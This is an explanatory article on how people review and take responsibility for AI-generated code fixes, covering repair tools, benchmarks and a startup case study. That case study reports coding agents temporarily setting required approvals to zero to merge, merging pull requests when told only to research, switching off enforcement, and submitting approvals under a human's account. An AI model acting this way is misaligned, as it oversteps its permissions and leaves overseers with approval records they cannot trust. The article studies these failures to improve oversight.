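# Human review and explanation of automatically generated code fixes

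## How automated fixes are made and where people enter

Automated program repair uses software to remove faults from other software. A fault, or bug, is a place where a program does something other than what its makers or users need, and a bug that an attacker can exploit is a vulnerability. A fix, or patch, is the change to the source code that removes the bug. Researchers have worked on automated repair since the early 2000s, at first with programs that tried many small edits until the tests passed. Most current tools rely on language models, which generate text and code in response to a written prompt. The newest tools are coding agents, in which a language model reads a project's files, edits them, runs commands and proposes a change with little step-by-step direction.

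Nearly all of these systems assume that a person will look at the fix before it takes effect, but for a long time repair researchers paid little attention to that person. Winter, Nowack and colleagues (2022), in *Let's Talk With Developers, Not About Developers*, reviewed 260 studies of automated repair and found that only 17 included any study with people. They also pointed out that with automated repair, developers spend less time looking for faults and more time telling a tool what they want and checking its output.

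### One fix, from report to release

Suppose a website's search page pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. (A version of this example appears in Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026).) A visitor who types a fragment of database language instead of a product name can make the database run it, an attack called SQL injection. The team learns of the problem from a user's bug report or an alert from a scanner that analyses the code without running it.

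A developer finds the line and rewrites it so that the database treats the search term purely as data. She then runs the test suite, a set of small programs that each run one part of the software and compare the result with the expected one. If she is careful, she also adds a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. She ends up with a diff, which lists the lines she removed and added in each file.

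She submits the diff as a pull request, which is a proposed change together with its description and discussion. Servers build the program with her change and run the tests again, a routine called continuous integration, or CI. A colleague reads the diff, perhaps asks for alterations, and approves it. The approval is recorded and allows the change in, but it does not by itself show that anyone examined the code. Someone then merges the change, or accepts it into the project's shared code, and users receive it in the next release.

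*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces this routine from the formal inspection meetings that Fagan introduced in 1976, through the mailing lists where open-source programmers posted patches for anyone to criticise, to GitHub, the code-hosting site that launched in 2008 and made the pull request popular. Many projects later began running automated checks before human review, so that reviewers would not waste time on changes that failed to build. Machine-written fixes now enter the same review queue as changes written by people.

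### The repair loop

A repair tool goes through roughly the same stages as the developer. It locates the fault, generates one or more candidate fixes, validates them, and submits one. The methods for each stage have changed a great deal.

The early tools either searched for a fix by trying large numbers of small mechanical edits, or filled in templates such as "check that this value exists before using it". Facebook (now Meta) built two well-known examples in the late 2010s. Getafix learned its templates by grouping similar edits that the company's engineers had made, and proposed fixes for warnings from a code analyser. SapFix started from crashes found by an automated testing tool. It could apply a template, try small mutations of the code, or undo the change that had introduced the crash. It then sent a surviving candidate to an engineer, who decided whether to accept it. Single-prompt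 tools came next. They give a language model the relevant code and a description of the fault, and the model responds once with a fix. Agents instead use the model in a loop.

**Locating the fault.** A classic method compares the lines executed by failing and passing tests, and flags those executed mostly by failing tests. A single-prompt tool generally has to be given the location. GitHub's Copilot Autofix, for instance, starts from a scanner alert that identifies a place in the code. An agent can search for the fault itself, which matters when the symptom and the cause are in different parts of the code. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a case from Google DeepMind's security agent in which the crash report showed a memory overflow, but the mistake was in how the program kept track of nested XML elements during parsing. The final patch changed only a few lines, but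 the agent needed a debugger and a code search to find them.

**Generating candidates.** Search and template tools can only produce the kinds of edits their designers or training history supplied, while a language model can write anything, including edits that do not apply to the file. The format a model has to write in also affects how often its patches work. When engineers at Meta gave a large model the right file and detailed instructions, 30% of its patches made the failing test pass if it had to write them as a standard diff, with line numbers, and 53% if it could write "search for this text, replace it with that". *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) traced five agents on 500 real bugs. Some refined a single patch repeatedly, while others produced several in parallel and ranked them. Some followed a fixed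 pipeline of subtasks, while others let the model decide what to do next.

**Validating.** By the usual standard, tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass. A fix that passes the available tests is called plausible, but it may not be correct. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, found 2026 models adding guard code that satisfied the tests but left the root cause in place. Search tools use the tests to filter many candidate fixes. A plain single-prompt tool validates the fix after the model has finished and doesn't send the result back to it. An agent gives the error messages to the model, which tries again. Validation also depends on having a test that shows the bug, and the agents that Ceka and colleagues traced often failed to write one. Those agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet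 and GPT-4o, models from 2024, so their failure rates are out of date, but validation still depends on a good test.

**Submitting.** The tool picks one of the remaining candidate fixes and submits it, either as a suggestion beside an alert or as a pull request with a description. From then on, people are supposed to decide what happens to the fix.

### A worked deployment: Meta's Engineering Agent

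*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public account of such a system in daily use. It describes an agent built at Meta on the company's Llama models. When a test fails in code that engineers have already merged, a rule-based bot gathers the error message, searches recent changes for the one that broke the test, and assigns the repair task to a responsible engineer. The agent automatically starts on the same task in the background. At each step, the model writes a short thought and picks one of 15 actions, such as searching the code, reading a file, making an edit or running the tests. It then uses the output of that action in the next step.

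On a benchmark of 123 real test failures, the agent solved 28.5% in a single attempt without feedback. With feedback from code analysis and from the tests, it solved 42.3%, in about 12 iterations. "Solved" here means only that the broken tests passed.

A fix must then clear three checks before any engineer sees it. First, the test that was failing has to pass. A patch can pass the test in a poor way, for instance by using an outdated library, so a second language model, acting as judge, has to classify it as one an engineer would probably find acceptable. Finally, the company's continuous integration system builds and tests the affected parts of the codebase.

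Engineers labelled 244 of the agent's patches by hand, 187 as unacceptable and 57 as acceptable. The judge rejected 72 of the unacceptable patches and 11 of the acceptable ones, so its rejections were usually right (72 out of 83), which is the figure Maddila and colleagues emphasise. But it passed 115 unacceptable patches and 46 acceptable ones, so a reviewer who relied on its passes in this sample would have been wrong more than two times in three. The judge reduces the number of patches people have to review but leaves most of the judging to them.

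The review request goes to the team that owns the broken test. The reviewer receives the diff, the original task, the results of the tests and other checks, and a link to the agent's trajectory, which records what the agent read, ran and wrote while making the fix. The reviewer can accept, modify or reject the fix.

Between February and April 2025, the agent published 1,589 fixes. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them, though even a single comment counted as a review. The other 304 received no recorded response. In total, 405 fixes were merged, which is 25.5% of those published and 31.5% of those reviewed.

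The merge rate is not the same as the share of fixes that were correct. Maddila and colleagues sorted 100 of the engineers' comments by theme, and 47 concerned tests that had already been repaired or that failed only occasionally for unrelated reasons. Many of those fixes were late or needless, whatever the quality of the code. Conversely, engineers sometimes merged a fix they thought less than ideal because it improved on the existing code. Some approved with a brief comment and moved on, as they would for a colleague's simple change.

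The comments also show problems that the three checks could not catch. Eleven were about the live system. In one of these, an engineer noted that a patch would have removed a setting still in use. Six were about cases where the agent altered the program, or undid the change that had broken the test, when the right fix was to update the test. The people who run the code have this kind of knowledge, but the review requests did not always reach the right person. One engineer wrote, "I have no context on this so probably can't review it." In response, Meta rewrote the titles and descriptions to make the agent's reasoning easier to follow, and worked with other teams on incentives to review more AI-generated code.

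### Security fixes, and the points where a person can act

Tools that repair vulnerabilities follow the same pattern, with higher stakes. CodeMender began as a Google DeepMind research project and by October 2025 had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. Popa and Flynn reported that human researchers reviewed every patch before submission, after which the outside projects had to accept each one. In July 2026 Google opened the tool to business customers in preview, and the customers' own developers took over the reviewing. It was still in preview in November, according to Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026).

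In the version of its system that GitHub (2024) introduced, a developer saw a proposed change with an explanation in ordinary language, and could accept, edit or dismiss it. That mode is still available, but GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning* also describes an agentic mode, now in preview, in which a user assigns an alert to an agent. The agent explores the codebase, writes a fix and re-runs the scanner, repeating these steps until it opens a pull request. Copilot Autofix handled more than 460,000 alerts in 2025, according to Clubic's *GitHub veut éliminer les failles avant chaque mise en prod*.

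People can enter these processes at five points, the first of which is choosing the task, before any code exists. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI* (2026), Marcelo Oliveira, a product vice-president at GitHub, argues against setting an agent on thousands of old alerts overnight. He recommends first removing duplicates and false findings, then ranking the rest by whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they can reach it in the running application, and how much the affected system matters. Otherwise, the backlog of alerts becomes a backlog of pull requests. This is vendor advice, but it rightly treats reviewers' time as the scarce resource.

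CodeMender users can steer the agent while it works by attaching a constraint to the request, for example that the fix must use a particular database helper. According to Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs*, the tool then generates a patch, applies it to a copy of the code in a sandbox (an isolated environment), builds the program and runs its tests. It then re-runs the attack that demonstrated the vulnerability to confirm that it no longer works, which is a stronger check than most ordinary bug fixes get. By default, the tool also asks the user to confirm each change to a file before writing it.

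A user can switch those confirmations off for a single run with a flag, or for all runs with a line in a settings file. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) write in *Now in preview* that developers manually review and approve CodeMender's patches before any code is committed to the repository. With confirmations off, the patch still lands only in the developer's working copy, and committing it is a separate step. But viewing the diff also takes a separate command, which a hurried developer can skip. Whether a person reviews the patch therefore depends more on how the customer configures the tool and what its developers do than on the tool itself.

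Review itself starts with the finished diff, and vendors acknowledge that their own validation has gaps. GitHub's agent re-runs only a standard set of scanner queries, so it cannot confirm that a fix resolves an alert from a customer's custom rules or from the extended security set. Reviewers have to check those fixes another way. Microsoft, which offers Copilot Autofix on Azure DevOps, warns users that suggestions may be incorrect, incomplete or insecure. It tells them to review the pull request, check that it resolves the alert without causing new problems, and test it before merging. GitHub's documentation, as quoted by TechTarget, says customers should consider updating their automated tests before turning the feature on. This is sensible, since inadequate tests can miss a bad fix.

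Someone then approves the fix, and someone merges it. According to Oliveira, GitHub is responsible for the quality of the fixes it suggests, and customers decide what gets merged, as with any other change. Reviewers can introduce flaws at this stage by editing the patch, which is one reason GitHub scans the pull request again after a local review.

The last point is after release, when the code handles real traffic and interacts with other services. Meta's system checks that the test failure has gone from the main codebase and then closes the task automatically. This confirms that the test passes, but little else. Other faults appear only in use. Help Net Security cites a study by New Relic, a company that sells monitoring software, in which AI-generated code produced nearly twice as many critical runtime problems as peer-reviewed code by engineers. Because other people had reviewed the engineers'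 code, the gap could come from who or what wrote the code, from the review, or from both.

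## What makes a fix correct

A generated fix is usually at least plausible by the time a reviewer opens it. The reviewer has to judge whether it is also correct and acceptable. A correct fix makes the program do what is required on all relevant inputs and breaks nothing else. An acceptable fix is a correct one that the project's maintainers would merge, given its style, its scope and the work of maintaining it.

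### Three fixes for one crash

Imagine a lender whose software has a function that returns the share of a borrower's payments that were late. Another function uses that number to set an interest rate. In Python:

```python
def late_share(payments):
    late = [p for p in payments if p.is_late]
    return len(late) / len(payments)

def choose_rate(borrower):
    if late_share(borrower.payments) < 0.05:
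        return BEST_RATE
    return STANDARD_RATE
```

A new borrower has made no payments, so the first function divides by zero and crashes. Someone reports the crash, and a developer adds one failing test:

```python
def test_no_payments():
    late_share([])    # passes if this line does not crash
```

Fix A adds two lines at the top of `late_share`:

```python
    if not payments:
        return 0
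```

Fix A is plausible but incorrect. It passes the test, but it gives a borrower with no history the same score as one who has paid on time for twenty years, so `choose_rate` gives both of them the best rate. This is arguably worse than the crash, which was at least easy to notice.

Fix B returns `None`, Python's value for "no data", and updates the code that uses the result:

```python
def late_share(payments):
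    if not payments:
        return None
    late = [p for p in payments if p.is_late]
    return len(late) / len(payments)

def choose_rate(borrower):
    share = late_share(borrower.payments)
    if share is not None and share < 0.05:
        return BEST_RATE
    return STANDARD_RATE
```

The change to `choose_rate` matters as much as the change to `late_share`. Without the `choose_rate` change, the test would still pass, but the program would crash one step later because Python cannot compare `None` with a number.

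Fix C makes the same changes as fix B and also rewrites the module that formats the lender's monthly statements. If the rewrite works, fix C is correct, but a maintainer still has good reason to refuse it. Someone must check hundreds of lines unrelated to the crash, and anyone who later investigates a fault in the statements will trace it to a change labelled as a late-payment fix.

All three fixes give the same test result. To tell A from B, a reviewer has to know what the lender uses the number for, and that information is in neither the test nor the crash report.

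### Tests as a partial specification

A specification sets out what a program must do. A test covers only a small part of it, usually a single input. The function above accepts any list of payments, but its test uses only the empty list and checks only that nothing crashes. A fix that returned 0, 1, `None` or an arbitrary string for that input would pass.

A repair tool that stops when the tests pass has no basis for choosing among fixes that pass. A fix overfits when it passes the tests it was built against but fails on other inputs. The problem is older than language models, and *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) traces it to two 2015 studies of repair tools. A search tool that tries enough edits will eventually find one that passes by luck. When an agent revises a fix, it gets feedback only from the cases the tests cover. Yu and colleagues suspect that training adds to the problem because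 developers reward models for passing tests, but their data cannot confirm this.

Visible tests can also miss a fault completely, so the repair tool gets no sign that anything is wrong. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, had three mid-sized models write solutions to programming problems and collected 488 that failed the full set of tests. Of these, 212 (43%) passed every test a repair tool could have seen. These were small, self-contained problems, not repairs to large projects.

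### Stronger tests for old answers

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, consists of 500 real issues (bug reports and change requests) from open-source Python projects. It grades an agent's patch with the project's own tests, including those the developers added with their fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write such tests to validate one specific change, not to define what any solution must do. OpenAI gives this as a reason the tests can be too strict. Yu and colleagues set out to show that they are also too lax.

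One example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change how Django hands a database password to another program. The new method accepts only text, so the developers converted the password to text first. Twenty-five patches by agents left out the conversion. They still passed the original test because its only password was "secret", which is already text. All 25 failed a new test that used a non-text password.

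SWE-ABS, the system that produced this test, works in two stages. In the first, it traces which lines of code affect the developers' fix or depend on it. A language model (GPT-5 in the main experiments) then writes tests that run the lines no test has reached. In the second, the model writes deliberately faulty versions of the developers' fix that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each version behaves differently from the developers' fix, and SWE-ABS generates tests that reject the faulty ones. It also loosens tests that reject versions equivalent to the developers' fix.

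Newly generated tests alone exposed at least one bad patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Reaching more lines raised this only to 198. A test can run every changed line without checking whether the result is right. The second stage, which added the faulty versions, raised the number to 251.

Yu and colleagues then graded 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete, typically handling the main case but missing an edge case. Fix A would fit in either group.

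The true share of wrong patches could be lower than 19.78%. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests by hand and found that in 53 tasks some were tied to details of the developers' own solution, so they revised or removed those tests. Without those 53 tasks, the count of rejected patches falls to 1,683, about 15% of the total. They describe the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is a share of tasks, not the share of valid patches that the tests reject. Strengthened tests can also check for more than the bug report requires. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that this may be true for 32 of 55 patches labelled wrong. However, the stronger tests still cover only a sample of possible inputs, so some of the 8,857 patches that passed them are probably wrong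 too.

### What maintainers would merge

SWE-ABS comes closer to measuring correctness than the original tests do. For acceptability, the most careful evidence is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (PRs are pull requests, and "main" is the project's shared code.) METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in the benchmark, to review 296 AI-written pull requests on 95 tasks. The maintainers decided whether to accept each one or request changes.

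The patches came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. For the main results, the maintainers saw only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted the others as rejected. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch, although they could sometimes have guessed from the style or recognised an old fix.

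METR also mixed in 47 of the original human-written fixes, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers approved only about 68% of these, though they rated around 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable. Acceptability therefore depends partly on who is reviewing. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by the rate for human fixes, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%.

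Even with this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower when based on maintainers' decisions than when based on test results. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, passed the tests half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but maintainers would have accepted its patches half the time only on tasks that take about 8 minutes.

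The maintainers rejected some patches as incorrect and others as unacceptable. The incorrect patches were plausible, like fix A, but did not solve the reported problem or broke other code. The others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which is closer to the trouble with fix C. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the approval rate barely changed, but the reason for many failures shifted from failed tests to poor code quality alone.

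The setting was unfair to the agents in some ways. They had one attempt each, while a human contributor would normally revise a pull request after comments, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the problems. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks.

All five models are now old, and METR warns that newer ones might do better. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a forum post about METR's data, observed that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for models after Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The closest equivalent since then is the benchmark in Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, for which more than 20 open-source maintainers defined "mergeable" for their own projects. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in the results.

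According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the FrontierCode benchmark scores each patch against a weighted list of criteria, and a patch that fails any criterion marked as a blocker gets a zero. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*, using Cognition's data for October 2026, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6 on the main set of 100 tasks. This is an average score, not a merge rate, so it cannot show whether the gap METR found has narrowed, but it suggests that current models still often fall short of what maintainers want.

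Some changes need fixing even after maintainers merge them. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and compared them with human ones in the same projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes as for the human ones. At the time of merging, the changes that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others.

### Security flaws and unneeded edits

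Most tests check that a feature works when people use it as intended, so they can miss vulnerabilities that matter when someone misuses it. A fix can therefore repair the reported bug, pass every test and make the program easier to attack. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) looked for such flaws in patches for more than 20,000 issues from the full SWE-bench collection. They ran three security scanners on the files before and after each patch, kept new warnings only in files that at least two scanners had flagged, and inspected each remaining warning by hand.

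Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, introduced 135 vulnerabilities by this count, compared with 12 in the developers' own fixes for the same issues. In one case, the task was to improve password hashing, which scrambles stored passwords so that a thief cannot read them. The project already had a method designed to withstand guessing, but Llama wrote a new one without this protection. It also added a password check based on MD5, an outdated algorithm that makes guessing far easier. A test that logs in with the right password and then with a wrong one would not detect these weaknesses.

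Even for Llama, the confirmed flaws affected fewer than one issue in a hundred, although the strict filter probably missed some. On the smaller test set of 2,294 issues, GPT-5.4 nano, a newer but small model, introduced three vulnerabilities and the developers two, too few to compare. All four agent systems that Sajadi and colleagues examined introduced vulnerabilities. OpenHands accounted for 44, but 35 of these came from three issues, and the patch for one of those issues was more than 500,000 lines long. OpenHands was using Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the time, so these counts are weak evidence of how often today's best agents introduce flaws. They show that a reviewer has to check for security problems separately from checking that the bug is fixed.

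A patch of 500,000 lines is an extreme case of the problem with fix C. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) measured ordinary cases, using 7,660 successful patches from 18 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra. The researchers split each patch into blocks of changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unnecessary.

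On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. Most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%), which a reviewer may well want. About 11% of the blocks of program code in the models' patches were unneeded, slightly less than in the developers' patches. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, about 20% were unneeded for both agents and developers, and the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

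Unneeded code in a generated fix can change what the program does, so reviewers cannot skip it. Goel and colleagues ran extra checks on the unneeded blocks from SWE-bench Verified and found that 89% changed the program's behavior, for example by hiding an error on a nearby input. Asking each model to justify its own changes and drop the rest found only about a third of the unneeded code. Removing everything the available tests did not require caught about two-thirds, but roughly one in nine of the trimmed patches then failed the benchmark's tests.

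This measure is only as reliable as its tests. In the lending example, the single test would still pass if someone undid fix B's change to `choose_rate`, so the method would label that change unneeded, although the program crashes without it. The comparison with developers is fragile for the same reason. When Goel and colleagues used a stricter check that also compared each block's effect with the developers' fix, the agents did worse than the developers instead of slightly better.

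### Would better tests make the reviewer unnecessary?

One response to these findings is to write better tests. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer at the Java company Azul, said "there may not be sufficient tests" when discussing the patches that METR's maintainers rejected. If he is right, thorough enough tests could replace the reviewer.

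Better tests would help. SWE-ABS caught thousands of patches that had passed as correct, at a cost of about five dollars for each task whose tests it strengthened. But a test needs a right answer to compare with, and SWE-ABS took its answers from fixes that developers had already written and merged, which a team with a new bug doesn't have. Yu and colleagues list this dependence on existing fixes among the method's limitations.

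In the lending example, one more line of testing would rule out fix A:

```python
    assert late_share([]) is None
```

Whoever writes that line has decided that the lender will not treat a new borrower as a perfect one. Another lender might want to offer first-time customers its best rate, and fix A would then produce the right rates. An agent could write the missing test, but if it has already settled on fix A, it may well write a test that expects 0. The fix would then pass the test, though both were wrong. The new line is also too strict, because it would reject a correct fix that signalled "no data" in some way other than `None`. So the person who writes it must decide which differences between solutions matter, as well as what the function should return.

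For the FrontierCode benchmark, maintainers had to spell out in advance what they would accept, and Cognition puts the effort at 40 hours per task. That makes sense for a benchmark, which uses the same criteria to grade many models. Few teams would spend a week specifying a fix they need once, so reviewers decide much of what is acceptable when they read the diff.

The reviewer may not know how to treat borrowers without a history either. Whoever sets the lender's credit policy has to decide that, and a report of a division by zero would not prompt a developer to ask them.

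## Review, approval and responsibility

A reviewer who doesn't know how the lender wants to treat new borrowers can still approve fix A. GitHub records the account that gave the approval, the version of the code approved, and the time, but not what the reviewer knew or checked.

Review is meaningful when the reviewer can understand the change, has the time and evidence to judge it, and can stop it. An expert can't judge a thousand-line diff in two minutes, and a newcomer may not understand it even with an afternoon to review it. If nobody has to heed the reviewer's objections, even a well-informed reviewer can only comment on the change.

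### From an approval to a person

Companies and auditors often treat an approval as evidence of oversight: a person's account approved the change, so a person oversaw it. That inference needs five premises:

1. The account stands for a person, so its owner made the decision it records.
2. That person read the change.
3. She understood it.
4. She could have refused it.
5. Her refusal would have kept the change out.

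When colleagues reviewed each other's handwritten code, they rarely had reason to doubt that the developer named as the author had written it. Coding agents can now use a developer's account, and one company has counted how often that happened.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks of development at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. Its software helps credit funds analyse borrowers' confidential financial documents. Prospective clients asked how the company protected those documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of a company's controls over data. SOC 2 calls for a company to authorise, test and approve its changes, but doesn't require a second person to take part. Bashi AI chose two-person review as its evidence. A change could enter the main codebase only if an account other than the author's had approved it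 and the required tests had passed.

The engineering team consisted of Manji and two software engineers. Manji ran many parallel sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used his GitHub account. One session reviewed his colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals in his name, usually through a script that first checked that the tests had passed.

Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the company merged 263 changes into the main codebase, excluding routine bot updates. All 263 satisfied the rule. For 71 of them (27%), an agent submitted the only valid approval, using Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also carried markers of agent work, but GitHub's records still showed one person checking another's code.

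For those 71 merges, the approval does not show whether the account's owner made the decision. Manji sometimes decided himself and had a session pass the decision on, and at other times he left the judgment to the session. He did not record which he had done, so nobody can now work out how many of the 71 a person decided. The other 192 merges rested on approvals from the two engineers' accounts. Manji had no transcripts from their machines, so he could not rule out that agents were involved there too. One engineer told him that review agents drafted the reviews and that the engineer decided what to post.

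Manji also asked both engineers whether they read and understood every changed line in pull requests that agents had built. On a five-point scale, one answered 3 and the other 4. The engineer who answered 3 reads a good part of each diff, leaves the line-by-line reading to agents, and then checks the agents' findings against real data.

This could be better review than reading every line. Both engineers said that their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff. In one case, an engineer ran a new test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed on the company's servers. The premise that the reviewer read the change is therefore too strict if it means she read every line. She only needs to know enough about the change to judge it. But as Manji points out, a reviewer who starts from an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed.

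The engineers could refuse a change and sometimes did. Reviewers asked for alterations on 18 of the 344 pull requests merged between 28 September and 16 October. Manji studied only merged pull requests, so we cannot tell from his figures how often a refusal kept a change out for good. Just after the period he studied, an engineer approved two agent-built changes on condition that someone also fixed a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged without the fix. To enforce a condition, a reviewer has to request changes and withhold approval until someone meets it.

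A rule against unapproved merges restrains agents only if they cannot turn it off. The agents used Manji's account, which had permission to change the settings that blocked such merges. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Written instructions were no more reliable. In August, an agent told to research a question and take no action merged two pull requests. Manji found no further suspension of the approval or test rule after 3 October, but the agents still had the access needed to suspend them.

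### Matching the approval to the code

Code can change after someone approves it. Suppose a reviewer approves fix B on Monday, and on Tuesday an agent removes the check in `choose_rate`. The pull request's history still includes Monday's approval, but nobody has approved the new version, which would crash.

Manji therefore wrote a check that looks only at the exact version merged. For each pull request, it takes the last version before the merge and looks for an approval of that version, given before the merge by an account other than the author's. It ignores an approval if GitHub has dismissed it or if the same reviewer later changed their verdict. The check then finds the latest run of the required tests on that version that began before the merge. That run must have passed before the merge, since a later result could not have informed the decision.

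The check uses GitHub's stored records instead of relying on GitHub's enforcement, so it can find merges that bypassed the rule. All 263 merges into the main codebase from 3 October passed, compared with 41 of 59 in the five days before. During an emergency security clean-up, agents had switched enforcement off around individual merges. While enforcement was off, a script checked a general status instead of the required tests and wrongly recorded four changes as passing.

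The check also found gaps where the rule did not apply. Agents often split a large change into a chain of pull requests that feed into one another before the last one enters the main codebase. On 14 October, an agent merged seven pull requests in such a chain within 58 seconds. Six of them relied on approvals of older versions, and tests on their new versions had not started. This broke no company rule, because the combined change needed its own approval and test run before entering the main codebase, and it got both. The engineer who gave that approval was responsible for 1,325 changed lines in 56 files, and the records cannot show how closely anyone reviewed the whole change.

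The check is useful for confirming that an approval applies to the code that was merged, but it does not show who decided to approve it. All 71 approvals submitted by agents passed the check.

Requiring approval of the exact version also means reviewers have to approve more often. In under three weeks, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals because the code had changed since the reviewer looked. In 29 of these cases, the only change was an update that brought in recent work from the main codebase. One engineer said that re-approving an unchanged diff took "close to zero effort". That is reasonable when nothing in the diff has changed, but frequent requests for such approvals may get reviewers used to approving without looking.

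Manji's report covers one startup with three engineers and two weeks of full enforcement. He directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, managed the two engineers he surveyed, and used Claude to help analyse the data and draft the paper. Outsiders cannot inspect the transcripts, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. But the main finding reflects badly on his own practice, so he had little reason to exaggerate it. He also checked 15 randomly selected approvals against the transcripts and found that an agent had submitted all of them. The case establishes that a working approval rule can produce a record of two-person control without evidence that a second person was involved. It can't show how common this is in other companies, or how often people review agents' changes at all.

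### The conditions for effective oversight

The five premises come from what an approval is meant to prove. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, started from a different question: what must be true of a person for her oversight of an AI system to reduce risk? Their team included philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists. They concluded that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

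- **Causal power.** She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation, including the risks, what she can do about them, and what would follow.
- **Self-control.** She can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires her to keep her attention on the task.
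- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

Sterz and colleagues treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing. They also regard effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how effective oversight needs to be depends on the setting. A one-line correction to a help page needs less than a change to how a bank stores passwords.

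Causal power includes being able to refuse a change and having that refusal bind. If an agent can set the number of required approvals to zero, the reviewer's power to reject is close to a pseudo-option. Reading and understanding the change contribute to epistemic access, which also covers facts outside the code, such as the lender's policy on new borrowers.

None of the five premises covers self-control or fitting intentions, so all of them could be true of a poor review. A reviewer who has lost concentration after thirty routine fixes might read the next one, understand what it does, and be able to block it, but not stop to ask whether it is right. Or she might notice a problem and approve the fix anyway, because her manager judges her by how many fixes her team ships. Sterz and colleagues discuss this second case under role conflicts, where one person has to oversee a system and also benefits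 from its output. Manji was in a similar position. He set the team's priorities and started the agents that wrote much of the code, his account approved other people's changes, and he could suspend the rule.

Sterz and colleagues define oversight as supervision by at least one natural person, so their four conditions for effective oversight presuppose that there is such a person. For 71 merges at Bashi AI, nobody could establish this from the records. An organisation therefore has to confirm that a person made the decision before it assesses how well placed that person was to make it.

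Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers form their own view before seeing a machine's answer, because the answer can anchor them and draw them towards evidence that agrees with it. In code review, a reviewer could read the bug report and write down what the fix should do before she opens the diff. For the lender's crash, she would ask what rate a borrower with no history should get. If she had already answered "the standard rate", she would probably notice that fix A returns 0. Forming a view first takes extra time, and people tend to dislike systems that require it.

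*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) relates the four conditions to the design of the overseer's job. An overseer is more likely to stay attentive if the work is stimulating and gives her some autonomy, and more likely to want to do the work well if she finds it worthwhile. By that standard, approving a queue of finished fixes all day is a badly designed job, even for someone with the right skills and permissions.

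The four conditions are a philosophical proposal supported by research on other kinds of automation, and nobody has derived a minimum standard for code review from them. They are most useful for identifying what a particular review process lacks.

### Who answers for a merged fix

Open-source projects accept code from strangers, so they have had to settle this question in writing. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has some of the most detailed rules, which now apply to a good deal of work. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads it, attributes many of the changes in a recent test release to "various AI fixes" in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*.

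Every Linux kernel patch must carry a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a named person certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The line alone does not guarantee that the code works. For generated code, *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel documentation, says that an AI agent must not add the line. The person who submits the patch must review all the generated code, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution.

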